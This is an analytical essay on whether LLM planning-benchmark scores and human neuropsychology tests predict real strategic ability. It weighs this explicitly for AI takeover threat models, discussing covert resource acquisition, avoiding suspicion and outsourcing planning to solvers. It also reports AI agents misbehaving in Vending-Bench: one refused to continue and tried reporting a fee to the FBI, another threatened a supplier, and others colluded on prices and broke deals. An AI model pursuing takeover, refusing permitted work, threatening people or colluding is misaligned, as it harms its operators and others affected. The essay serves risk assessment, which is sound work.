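PlanU's much higher scores show that it helps to respond to what happens, but they don't show how well a model would do on its first attempt. PlanU's search runs actions in the environment and returns to the initial state for each new round, so the system can practise. A system attempting a takeover could rehearse some parts, such as an attack on a copy of some software, but it could not undo people's suspicions before trying again.

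A simpler test by Deng and colleagues isolates one error. A model chooses between a stock that always earns 0.9 and one that has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. The first earns more on average, 0.9 against 0.6. Four existing methods did poorly, including two whose prompts told the model to consider uncertainty. One of them, a search method called RAP, keeps only the most frequent result of each action, so it treats the risky stock as if it always earned 1. This causes no error in classical planning, where every action has only one result.

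The researchers also added random flight and train delays to 45 travel-planning tasks. With step-by-step prompting, the plans satisfied about 2% of the constraints on average. PlanU raised this to 22%, which is still low for ordinary trips.

### Blocksworld with hidden blocks

*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) turns Blocksworld into a simulation in which a model acts and sees the results. The model can ask for the rules and the current state, submit a plan to a checker, and move blocks one action at a time. When an action breaks a rule, the simulation returns an explanation.

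The benchmark has 50 tasks in five categories. Jobs and colleagues ran each task once with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Category (10 tasks each) | Success | Average planning attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Some blocks have to move out of the way first | 70% | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible | 100% | 1.8 | $0.08 |
| Extra rules about block sizes | 70% | 2.2 | $0.50 |
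| Hidden blocks | 60% | 3.1 | $0.63 |

In the last category, the model sees the names of only the top two blocks in each stack. To find a block further down, it has to move others or reason about where the block must be. Success was lowest here, but the difference from the basic category was two tasks out of ten and could easily be chance. The difference in effort is more informative, since the model needed almost three times as many planning attempts and nine times as much time, and for the first time it called tools with the wrong block names.

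On impossible tasks, o3's result was perfect, whereas the older models in the study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues did poorly. However, o3 could submit plans to the checker, and it sometimes wrongly called a solvable task impossible when there were rules about block sizes. Its instructions also told it to fetch the rules, check its plan and confirm the result, so the test does not show whether it would have checked on its own.

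Hidden blocks are also a mild form of partial observability, because no one is deliberately concealing them, they stay where they are, and the model can look under a stack without lasting consequences. Jobs and colleagues left random failures, collapsing stacks and changing goals for later work.

### How far to plan into the unknown

A planner that lacks information can guess and plan all the way to the goal, or plan only as far as it can see. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared these strategies, which they call aggressive and conservative, in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. They tested three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in two text-based worlds.

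In Coin Collector, the model has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building, but it isn't told how the rooms connect. In some versions, the prompt gives aggressive planners statistics about the 100 test maps, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. In the second world, a version of the simulated household ALFWorld, the model has to move an object between rooms without being told where the object is, so it has to rely on common sense about where people keep things.

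The aggressive and conservative strategies reached the goal about equally often, but they differed in how many failed attempts and model calls they made. In Coin Collector without statistics, the aggressive planners made many more failed attempts and saved few calls. With statistics, they needed around 40% fewer calls than the conservative planners but still made more failed attempts. The pattern was less clear in ALFWorld. When the models wrote PDDL files for a conventional planner instead of planning themselves, the aggressive strategy led to fewer failed attempts than the conservative one.

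Huang and colleagues recommend guessing when failures do little harm and caution when they do serious harm or can't be undone. Their experiments support the first recommendation better than the second, because a failed action in their simulations produced an error message and left the state unchanged, so no failure was irreversible. In a covert takeover attempt, the most important difference would be between succeeding without a failure and succeeding after several, and success rates that ignore failed attempts would hide it.

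They also conclude that language models treat probabilities "nearly as facts", because models using the aggressive strategy wrote likely connections into their PDDL files as certain. But the strategy required them to fill in every missing fact, and ordinary PDDL cannot state that a connection is 83% likely. The models also used high probabilities more often than low ones, as a sensible guesser would. The result shows a risk in combining language models with classical planners, but it is weak evidence that the models misunderstand probability. The statistics were also accurate, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model receives bad information.

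*Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes that a separate program, rather than the language model, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The model receives only the resulting belief and picks an action. The paper proves that this combination acts on a consistent belief, but a consistent belief doesn't guarantee good actions. The program also needs a POMDP, so someone has to write down the possible states and their probabilities first.

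### Choosing the goal and building the model

In all of these extensions, someone other than the planner supplies the goal and the model. A POMDP can represent uncertainty about the current state, but it specifies in advance which states are possible and which outcomes are worth having. In a takeover scenario, much of the planner's work would be to determine both.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described this gap in a 1973 article on ill-structured problems. Roughly, a well-structured problem has a definite test of whether a solution works and a space of possible states to search. Blocksworld has both. An architect designing a house starts with neither, because the client's wishes are vague and nobody can list all possible houses. The architect discovers many of the requirements only while working on the design.

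Simon thought the boundary was vague and that people solve ill-structured problems by turning them into a series of well-structured ones. Once the architect has settled the floor plan, routing the pipes is close to a puzzle. If Simon was right, skill at formal planning would be useful in many parts of a strategic project, including a takeover. But a planning benchmark starts with a problem that someone has already structured, so its scores don't directly measure the ability to structure one. The closest evidence so far is that the models did poorly at writing rules in ALPSBench.

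The statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar limit from decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first would require people to choose a single plan for their whole lives, with a response to everything that might happen. Savage thought this was absurd, and impossible even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead decide within what he called small worlds, simplified models that ignore most distinctions.

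In Savage's best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three actions are enough to describe this decision, because little else affects the omelette. Savage knew of no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

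The belief update in a POMDP shows why that judgement matters. Suppose the bakery owner models demand in her new city as low, medium or high, and updates her beliefs perfectly after each day at the market stall. Bayes' rule can shift probability between the states in S but can't add new ones, so if the city is about to close the street for two years of roadworks and she left that possibility out, she may never take it into account, however many customers she counts.

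## How puzzle tests relate to everyday planning in people

People can also plan well when given a complete problem but badly when they have to organise one themselves. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking and behaviour, have described patients like this for decades. One of their standard planning tests closely resembles Blocksworld, so their work offers some evidence about how well puzzle scores predict planning elsewhere.

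### The Tower of London

The British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice devised the Tower of London test in the early 1980s. The usual version has three coloured beads and three pegs, which can hold three, two and one beads respectively. The person sees a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and has to turn the first into the second by moving one bead at a time. Examiners often count how many problems the person solves in the fewest possible moves, which makes it a test of optimal planning.

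Suppose a red bead is on top of a green one on the tall peg, a blue bead is alone on the middle peg, and the short peg is empty. The goal is for the red and blue beads to swap places. This takes three moves if either bead goes to the short peg first. Moving the red bead straight to the middle peg is tempting, but the solution then takes four moves because the red bead covers the blue one and has to come off again. Each bead is in the other's way, as in the deadlocks that make it hard to find shortest plans in Blocksworld.

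The Tower of London also satisfies the assumptions of classical planning. Its main difference from Blocksworld is that the pegs fill up, so a person can't just take everything apart and rebuild it, as they could on the Blocksworld table, which has room for every block. There are six ways to divide three beads among the pegs and six orders for the colours, which gives only 36 arrangements, compared with 501 for five blocks. The puzzle can still be difficult for people, who have to keep track of the moves in their heads.

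### Three patients and their errands

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three patients with injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. According to *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review by Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) of research on the foremost part of the brain, the patients scored above 112 on both the verbal and performance scales of a standard intelligence test. The average score is 100, and about 79% of people of the same age score below 112.

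Shallice and Burgess gave the patients two new tests, each made up of fairly simple tasks that they had to organise for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes.

In the Six Elements Test, a person receives materials for six tasks and has to attempt all of them within a time limit, while following rules about their order. There isn't enough time to finish everything, and nothing signals when to switch, so the person has to decide when to leave one task unfinished and start another.

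The Multiple Errands Test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. Participants ran errands, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what was needed to send a postcard, under rules such as spending as little money as possible.

All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out memory or motivation problems as the explanation. They argued that the patients formed intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay without a reminder in their surroundings. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*, which builds on this work, notes that patients with frontal damage could explain that they were supposed to switch between the six tasks but were less likely than healthy people to do so.

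If this explanation is right, a tower puzzle would not detect the problem, because the goal arrangement stays in view throughout and the person never has to reactivate an intention. A Blocksworld prompt likewise lists every goal fact. But someone queueing for bread has to remember the postcard without a reminder.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the contrast. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (Alderman, Burgess and colleagues, 2003) describes the three patients as otherwise unimpaired on tests of executive function (the control of attention, planning and behaviour). But in the 1991 study, only two of the three did well on a variety of other tests of frontal-lobe function.

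Two clear cases prove that people can score well on tests and still organise their everyday lives poorly, but they do not show how often this happens. The patients were also not a random sample of people with high scores. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess created the errands test because they and others had noticed patients who showed this contrast. They had also observed that standard tests rarely require people to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

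### Larger groups of patients

Chau and colleagues describe a study that compares a puzzle with realistic planning more directly. It tested 18 patients with damage that included the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain. They generally performed normally on a standard tower task but planned poorly when they had to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within limits such as cost and time.

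Another patient in the review had been an architect. After his injury, he scored average or better on a wide range of tests, but he could no longer produce designs and had to retire. On a realistic interior-design task, he used his existing knowledge to structure the problem and then made no further progress. He could at least begin the structuring that Simon described, so being able to structure a problem may not be enough to solve it.

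In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Daniel Tranel and colleagues gave versions of both 1991 tests to 54 people. They were mainly interested in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such damage can severely disrupt a person's work and social life while leaving standard test scores intact. For the errands test, participants went to a shopping mall, where they had to make six purchases, find four pieces of information and check in once.

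| Group | People | Average errors on the errands | Average number of the six tasks attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 9 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The three groups of patients did not differ significantly on the standard tests. On the errands, the ventromedial group made more than twice as many errors as the healthy group, and significantly more than the patients with damage outside the prefrontal region. It did not differ significantly from the group with other prefrontal damage, and no groups differed significantly on the Six Elements Test. The study therefore supports the 1991 result only for the errands.

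Tranel and colleagues also examined whether the 34 patients' scores on the standard tests predicted their performance on the new ones. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the Trail Making Test, the person connects numbers and letters in order. Scores on these tests had several significant correlations with the Six Elements and errands results, generally between .4 and .6 in size. An earlier study that used a simplified version of the errands found correlations of .5 to .6 with card sorting.

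Intelligence and memory scores did not correlate significantly with either of the new tests. But with 34 people, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The significant correlations may also be too high, because only large ones could pass that threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much the errands add to standard tests. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, emphasised "striking dissociations" between tests of multitasking and standard tests such as card sorting. Alderman and colleagues found that their simplified errands distinguished patients from healthy people well, even after accounting for general cognitive ability. Tranel and colleagues doubted that the errands would help doctors diagnose individual patients, because the group differences were not dramatic, the test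 took a lot of work, and card sorting and trail making already captured some of the same information. They suggested that the type of injury might explain the disagreement, since most of their patients had had strokes or operations for benign tumours, while head injuries were more common in Burgess's studies.

The errands are also still a test, in which an observer follows the person through a short list that someone else wrote. Even a high correlation between puzzle scores and performance on the errands would not show that a puzzle predicts how well someone manages a household or a job for a year.

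### Poor puzzle scores and good everyday planning

The patients described so far did well on structured tests and badly outside them. Finding people who reliably fail tower puzzles but plan well in everyday life would be stronger evidence against inferring poor planning ability from a low score. Clinical case studies are unlikely to include such people, because someone who manages daily life well has little reason to see a neuropsychologist.

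The correlations suggest mismatches in this direction should be common. Suppose scores for puzzles and everyday planning both follow a bell curve and correlate at .5, the middle of the range that Tranel and colleagues found for card sorting and trail making. About 24% of people in the bottom quarter on the puzzle would then be above average at everyday planning, and the same share of the top quarter would be below average.

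Some of these mismatches would only reflect an unusually bad or lucky day. The calculation shows that a moderate correlation leaves room for good planners with poor puzzle scores, but it doesn't show that their difficulty with puzzles is lasting. To establish a real case of a good planner who struggles with puzzles, a researcher would have to test the same person repeatedly and rule out other reasons for failing, such as colour blindness or a tremor.

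### Running a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner tried making the test more like real life. In a study he and his colleagues published in 1983, each of 48 participants served as mayor of Lohhausen, a small computer-simulated town, for ten simulated years. They had far more power than a real mayor has.

Participants were told only to look after the town's well-being. They had to decide what that meant, ask for the information they wanted, and discover how housing, jobs, taxes and other things affected one another. The simulation had around 2,000 variables, and the town kept changing while the mayor was thinking about something else. Lohhausen therefore had a vague goal, hidden facts and a changing world, which the Tower of London and Blocksworld lack, but it had no opponent trying to outwit the mayor.

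Participants' intelligence scores had little relation to how well their towns did. According to *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, the pioneers of this research responded to such findings by arguing that intelligence tests are bad predictors of performance on complex problems because the tests' tasks are static, transparent and well defined. They took correlations of zero as evidence of a separate ability, which they called operative intelligence.

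The paper objects that these researchers had not shown that different simulations measured the same ability, or that success in a simulation predicted anything outside it. Without such evidence, a zero correlation could also mean that the simulation scores were mostly noise. Each mayor governed Lohhausen only once, so one early decision could affect everything that followed, and the researchers had to choose how to measure the town's success over ten years.

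Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that is not due to chance the reliability of a test. If two tests measure abilities with a true correlation of r_true, the correlation between their scores should be about

r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

where rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true correlation is .6, the reliability of the intelligence test is .9 and that of the simulation is .3. The expected correlation is then .6 × √0.27, or about .31. In a study of 48 people, chance could easily move the result anywhere from .03 to .55. Researchers could therefore find almost no correlation between two abilities that are in fact strongly related.

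The same thing could happen with language models. If researchers compared models' planning scores with their profits from a single run of a business simulation, a weak correlation might mean that the puzzles were irrelevant to business skill, or only that one run was too noisy to measure it.

### Better measures or simpler problems

Later researchers often used smaller simulations. The most common is probably Tailorshop, which *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes as a shirt factory with 24 variables. A participant sets prices, wages and staff numbers each month and tries to improve the business over a year.

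*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with a total of 13,740 participants. Theories had ranged from treating intelligence and complex problem solving as completely separate to treating them as identical. The average correlation between scores on the two was .433, so intelligence scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in problem-solving scores. Some of the remaining variation is presumably noise.

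The correlation depended on how researchers measured complex problem solving and was strongest for the newest approach. *Complex problem solving* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015) describes that approach's most common test, MicroDYN. Participants work on a series of small systems, usually with three inputs and three outputs, for about five minutes each. They experiment with the inputs, draw a diagram of what affects what, and try to bring the outputs to specified values.

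MicroDYN gives reliable scores, but psychologists disagree about what it measures. In *When Less Is Less*, Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017) consider this approach useful for studying specific aspects of problem solving but of limited value as a measure of the whole ability. Participants still have to discover how each system works, but the targets are now exact, so nobody has to decide what it would mean for a town to do well.

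The correlation may therefore be higher because the newer tests have less noise, which reveals a relationship that was always there, or because they resemble intelligence tests more closely. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* argues that the emphasis on traditional measures of test quality has favoured simpler tasks. It also notes that researchers often discount complex simulations as measures of intelligence because it is hard to get reliable scores from them that correlate well enough with static intelligence tests. If researchers choose their simulations partly for agreement with intelligence tests, some of the agreement they later find results from that choice.

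Researchers who want to measure strategic competence in AI systems face a similar trade-off. Short simulations with exact targets give more reliable scores than long ones with vague goals, but they cover less of the ability and are more like puzzle tests.

### From people to language models

The human correlations can't simply be applied to language models. A person's score on a standard test has meaning because examiners can compare it with the scores of many people of the same age, who have broadly similar brains and a great deal of shared experience. Someone who solves a tower puzzle can usually also remember a short list, recognise a shop and notice that it is closed, but a language model with the same puzzle score may lack these abilities.

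The patient studies also assume that most people's brains work in similar ways, which lets researchers treat a selective loss after an injury as evidence about how planning works in people generally. A language model that solves puzzles but fails at errands may never have had the missing ability, and its failure may not tell us much about a model with different training.

The Tower of London is also new to most people who take it, while shopping is familiar. A language model may instead be familiar with the puzzle and have had little practice at organising errands.

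Even similar failures can have different causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks, which resembles the behavior of the patients who failed to switch. Shallice and Burgess attributed the patients' failure to difficulty reactivating an intention without a reminder. An agent may instead have lost the relevant text because its record of the task grew too long, or it may have misread the result of an earlier action.

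Researchers can still use the design of these studies to test language models without assuming that the correlations found in people apply to them. In the study by Tranel and colleagues, the groups of patients had similar scores on standard tests but different results on the errands. A comparable experiment could give several language models with equal planning scores six open-ended tasks each, with too little time to finish them and no reminders to switch. Repeated runs would show whether the models' results differed by more than chance. If they did, the planning score would not measure something that matters for how those models organise open-ended work.

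## Whether a low score shows strategic weakness

Anyone who finds a poor planning score reassuring relies on four premises:

1. The model fails formal planning tasks.
2. It fails because it can't plan.
3. Strategy requires the kind of planning that the model can't do.
4. Nothing else, such as feedback or a separate program, can make up for the weakness.

A low score alone does not show strategic weakness. A model that misunderstood the answer format might still plan well, and a model that can't plan might still be dangerous if it can run a program that plans for it.

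### How much the score depends on the prompt

A single score can make a model look considerably weaker than it is, because scores depend on the prompt. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 tasks when prompted in ordinary English with one worked example, but only 75 when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the same tasks in PDDL. A worked example can also lower a score. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, solved 284 tasks with an example and 376 without one.

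Still, the models of 2023 and most of 2024 failed, whatever the prompt. Llama solved 376 (63%) of the Blocksworld tasks, which have at most five blocks, and this was the best result in the 2024 study by any model without special training in reasoning. The study also used Mystery Blocksworld, a version with misleading names, in which picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". No model without such training solved even 5% of the Mystery tasks.

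### Other reasons for failing

Some failures have little to do with planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt Mystery Blocksworld, saying that answering would be harmful. The researchers left its score blank, but an automatic grader would have recorded a zero. o1-preview sometimes ignored the required format, so the researchers had another model rewrite its plans before checking them. They also found that the length of its reasoning stopped increasing as tasks required longer plans, and suspected a limit on its reasoning that may have lowered its score.

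GPT-3's low score on Blocksworld also partly reflected unfamiliarity with the tasks. After training on 1,000 solved examples, it solved 122 of the 600 test tasks, up from six. Valmeekam and colleagues considered this a limited improvement, since the model still failed about 80% of the test tasks.

These explanations don't fully account for GPT-4's low scores. Valmeekam and colleagues regraded its Blocksworld plans, ignoring every precondition and every fact that an action makes false. Under those rules no action is impossible and no step can undo another, yet about 39% of the plans still missed the goal. GPT-4 also did poorly on Mystery Blocksworld when the prompt explained how to translate the strange names back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, solving just 10% of the tasks. If it could translate the names and then plan as usual, it should have come close to the 34% it solved in ordinary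 Blocksworld.

### People on the same puzzles

To find out how hard the tasks are for people, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants one Blocksworld task each, picked at random from the set used for the models. The participants saw the same description of the rules and a worked example. According to an earlier version of the paper, they first wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by choosing from a list of actions, and earned a bonus if the plan was valid.

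Of the 50 participants, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody had asked for an optimal plan. GPT-4's success rate was less than half as high.

Eleven people failed a puzzle with no more than five blocks, but this doesn't show that all 11 are poor strategists. Each person attempted only one task, so a failure could reflect either a slip or a lasting difficulty. The sample was also small, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%. The list of actions also helped people avoid formatting mistakes.

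Kambhampati reported an even smaller study of Mystery Blocksworld in his 2024 slides. Five people each received $10 to attempt one task and another $15 if they solved it, and all five succeeded. All five would succeed about one time in 20 even if only 55% of people could solve such a task. But the study does show that people can work from the rules alone when the names are misleading, which GPT-4 almost never managed. The premise that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't plan is therefore well supported, at least for planning from unfamiliar rules.

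### Knowing the steps and putting them together

The case for treating that failure as a strategic weakness rests on a distinction that applies beyond blocks. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati distinguishes between knowing the steps of a plan and putting them together. A wedding plan can look convincing even though its steps interfere with each other. The caterer may need the guest count before replies are due, or the venue deposit may use up the money for the photographer. The plan fails even though each step is sensible on its own, much as stacking A on B too early gets in the way of the rest of the tower.

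Kambhampati argued that when researchers report successful planning by language models, either the subgoals hardly interfere with each other or a person is resolving the conflicts, perhaps without realising it. He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. He also mentioned news reports that sellers had used language models to generate most of the text of travel guides, which disappointed buyers who tried to use them. In his slides he cited a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo solved 0.6% of 1,000 requests.

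A model that could only write outlines of plans, even impressive ones, would be a poor strategist in a takeover attempt, where this weakness would matter more than in planning a wedding. Acquiring money or computing power makes later steps possible, but it also leaves traces that could reveal the plan. People who noticed a flaw in the plan would try to stop it rather than fix it. The training text also contains no successful AI takeover for a model to imitate.

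How much the weakness matters depends on how many mistakes the planner can repair. Suppose a plan has ten points where one step could spoil another, and the planner overlooks each conflict with a probability of 20%. If every overlooked conflict is fatal, the plan succeeds with probability

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If the planner can repair nine out of ten conflicts as they appear, only 2% of them are fatal, and the probability is

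0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

The same planner is nearly useless in the first case and fairly reliable in the second. Ordinary projects tend to be more like the second case. A host, for example, can order ten spare meals or phone the caterer. A covert takeover attempt might be closer to the first.

The defence gives less support to the puzzles themselves. Strategy requires fitting steps together, but people often do this with familiar recipes that already put the steps in a workable order. Kambhampati accepted that a model that has seen a very similar case may not need to fit any steps together. Obfuscated puzzles remove that help, so they test this ability under conditions that few real planners face. People's performance on puzzles also correlates moderately with their everyday planning, which suggests that failing one is only partial evidence of failing the other.

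### Planning with a checker

Kambhampati's own research gives a good reason to doubt the premise that nothing else can make up for poor planning. He and his colleagues developed LLM-Modulo, an arrangement in which a language model proposes plans and other programs check them. The simplest version is a loop:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. A checker, such as VAL, runs through the plan using a correct description of the domain.
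3. If the plan fails, the checker reports the fault, such as an action whose preconditions were not true.
4. The model receives the report and writes a new plan.
5. The loop ends when a plan passes or the model reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

The combined system may return no plan, but it never returns one that the checker has rejected.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on tasks that GPT-4 had failed, with a limit of 15 rounds of feedback.

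| Domain | Failed tasks retried | Solved with feedback | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 50 | 41 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 50 | 35 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 50 | 5 (10%) | 7.0 |

If those 50 Blocksworld tasks were typical of GPT-4's failures, feedback would raise its overall success rate from 34% to about 88%. The same calculation for Mystery Blocksworld gives an increase from 4% to only 14%. Feedback therefore made up for much of GPT-4's weakness when the names were familiar, but little of it when they weren't.

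GPT-4's plans were also useful as first drafts. In Blocksworld, LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a draft until it works, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from nothing and 20.1 from a random plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's drafts were no better than starting from nothing.

### Handing the search to a planning program

A language model can also leave the search entirely to another program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a system that does this without human help. A language model reads a task in English and writes it in PDDL. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and a validation program reports errors in the PDDL. The model then chooses a type of repair, such as correcting the syntax or looking for a missing constraint. This cycle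 can repeat up to four times, and the model then translates the plan into English.

The table shows average success rates on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of which are obfuscated. A revised version of the study added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | Alone | With a planning program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
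| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini but did far worse without the planner. The gap is unlikely to reflect planning ability and may come from GPT-5.4's settings, such as how much it reasoned before answering. On the obfuscated version of Logistics, it solved 7% of the tasks alone and 100% with the planner. Judging by the 7% alone would badly underestimate a system that can run other software.

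The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5-mini, not VAL, judged whether each plan was correct. When the researchers had it judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on a set of PlanBench tasks varied by up to ten percentage points. That variation is small compared with GPT-5.4's gain of 70 points, but not compared with GPT-5-mini's gain of 15. The method can also lower a model's success rate. On difficult Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 78% to 20%, perhaps because it made mistakes when translating the puzzles into PDDL.

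Planning programs are easy to obtain. Fast Downward, which La Malfa and colleagues also used, solved all 600 standard Blocksworld tasks in the 2024 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, averaging about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The premise that nothing else can do the planning is therefore false for problems that someone has described correctly.

The premise is more plausible for the rest of strategy, because VAL and Fast Downward need a correct description of the problem, and the models in ALPSBench were poor at writing one for unfamiliar domains. No program can reliably check, for example, whether a particular official will believe a lie.

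Kambhampati also warned in his slides against confusing acting with planning. A model that calls tools in an order people worked out has not planned that order. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, people designed the overall process, although the model chose the repairs. For takeover risk, whether the whole system can plan matters more than which component does the planning. But if nobody had built such a system, the model would have to recognise for itself that a planner would help, and then describe the problem correctly.

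### A poor puzzle solver that ran a business

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a useful case for checking whether performance on puzzles differs from performance on longer projects. In the 2024 study, it solved 346 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks when given a worked example. In Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 19 with an example and none without one.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, tests how an AI agent runs a simulated business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for products and wholesalers online, orders by email, and instructs a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high, and demand varies with the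 weather and the day of the week.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock valued at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. The human baseline was one person who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task and finished with $844. Sonnet's runs were longer, averaging roughly 120 simulated days to the human's 67, but it also gained more than twice as much per day. The human tried negotiating prices but never discovered, as Sonnet did, that some days brought more sales.

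The average combines runs with very different results. Only three of Sonnet's five runs increased its net worth, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. Its worst run made no sales and ended with $476. Much of its wealth was unsold stock, and only one run finished with more cash than it started with.

In the worst run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, but the worker found nothing to put in the machine. The agent also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, so it declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. It could have recovered by waiting for the email that confirmed the delivery.

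Other models failed in similar ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already arrived. In one run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked. Running out of memory does not seem to be the main cause. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and the two dates were almost unrelated across the models.

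These are mostly failures to notice and recover from a mistake, and classical planning doesn't test for them because every action works as expected. Conversely, the business rarely required the agent to work out a difficult sequence of steps. Backlund and Petersson deliberately made each task simple so that the challenge would come from the length of the run. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

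### What the comparison can show

One such case is enough to refute the claim that a model with a near-zero score on obfuscated puzzles can't run a simple business at a profit. It doesn't show how often models with such scores can do so. The two studies may also have tested different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic released an updated model under the same name in October 2024, after the puzzle study and before the business one.

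The contrast also depends on which puzzle score one chooses. Four models appear in both studies.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Vending-Bench average | Vending-Bench worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 3% | $2,218 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 1% | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | Refused | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0% | $582 | $421 |

Sonnet led on ordinary Blocksworld and in the business, as expected if low scores show strategic weakness. But GPT-4o solved more than three times as many Blocksworld tasks as GPT-4o mini and ended with less money. With four models and five runs each, neither pattern is reliable. The safest conclusion is that the obfuscated score was a poor guide to Sonnet's performance in a familiar setting, and the ordinary score might have been a better one.

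### Newer versions of the vending test

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. According to Epoch AI's page on the second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now lasts a full simulated year, and the agent has to deal with adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a more recent vending benchmark, describes a further version called the Arena, in which several agents compete with one machine each.

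Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported results from August in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. After learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

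That figure isn't comparable with Sonnet's $2,218, because the runs are longer and the rules are different. By one late-2025 estimate, a good strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2 without competitors, so agents may still have a lot of room to improve. *AutoVend* also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

Unlike puzzles, the competition requires each agent to deal with others that may break their promises. But it is unlikely to provide another example of a model that runs a business well despite solving puzzles poorly, because recent models tend to do well on small puzzles too.

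### How quickly the evidence expires

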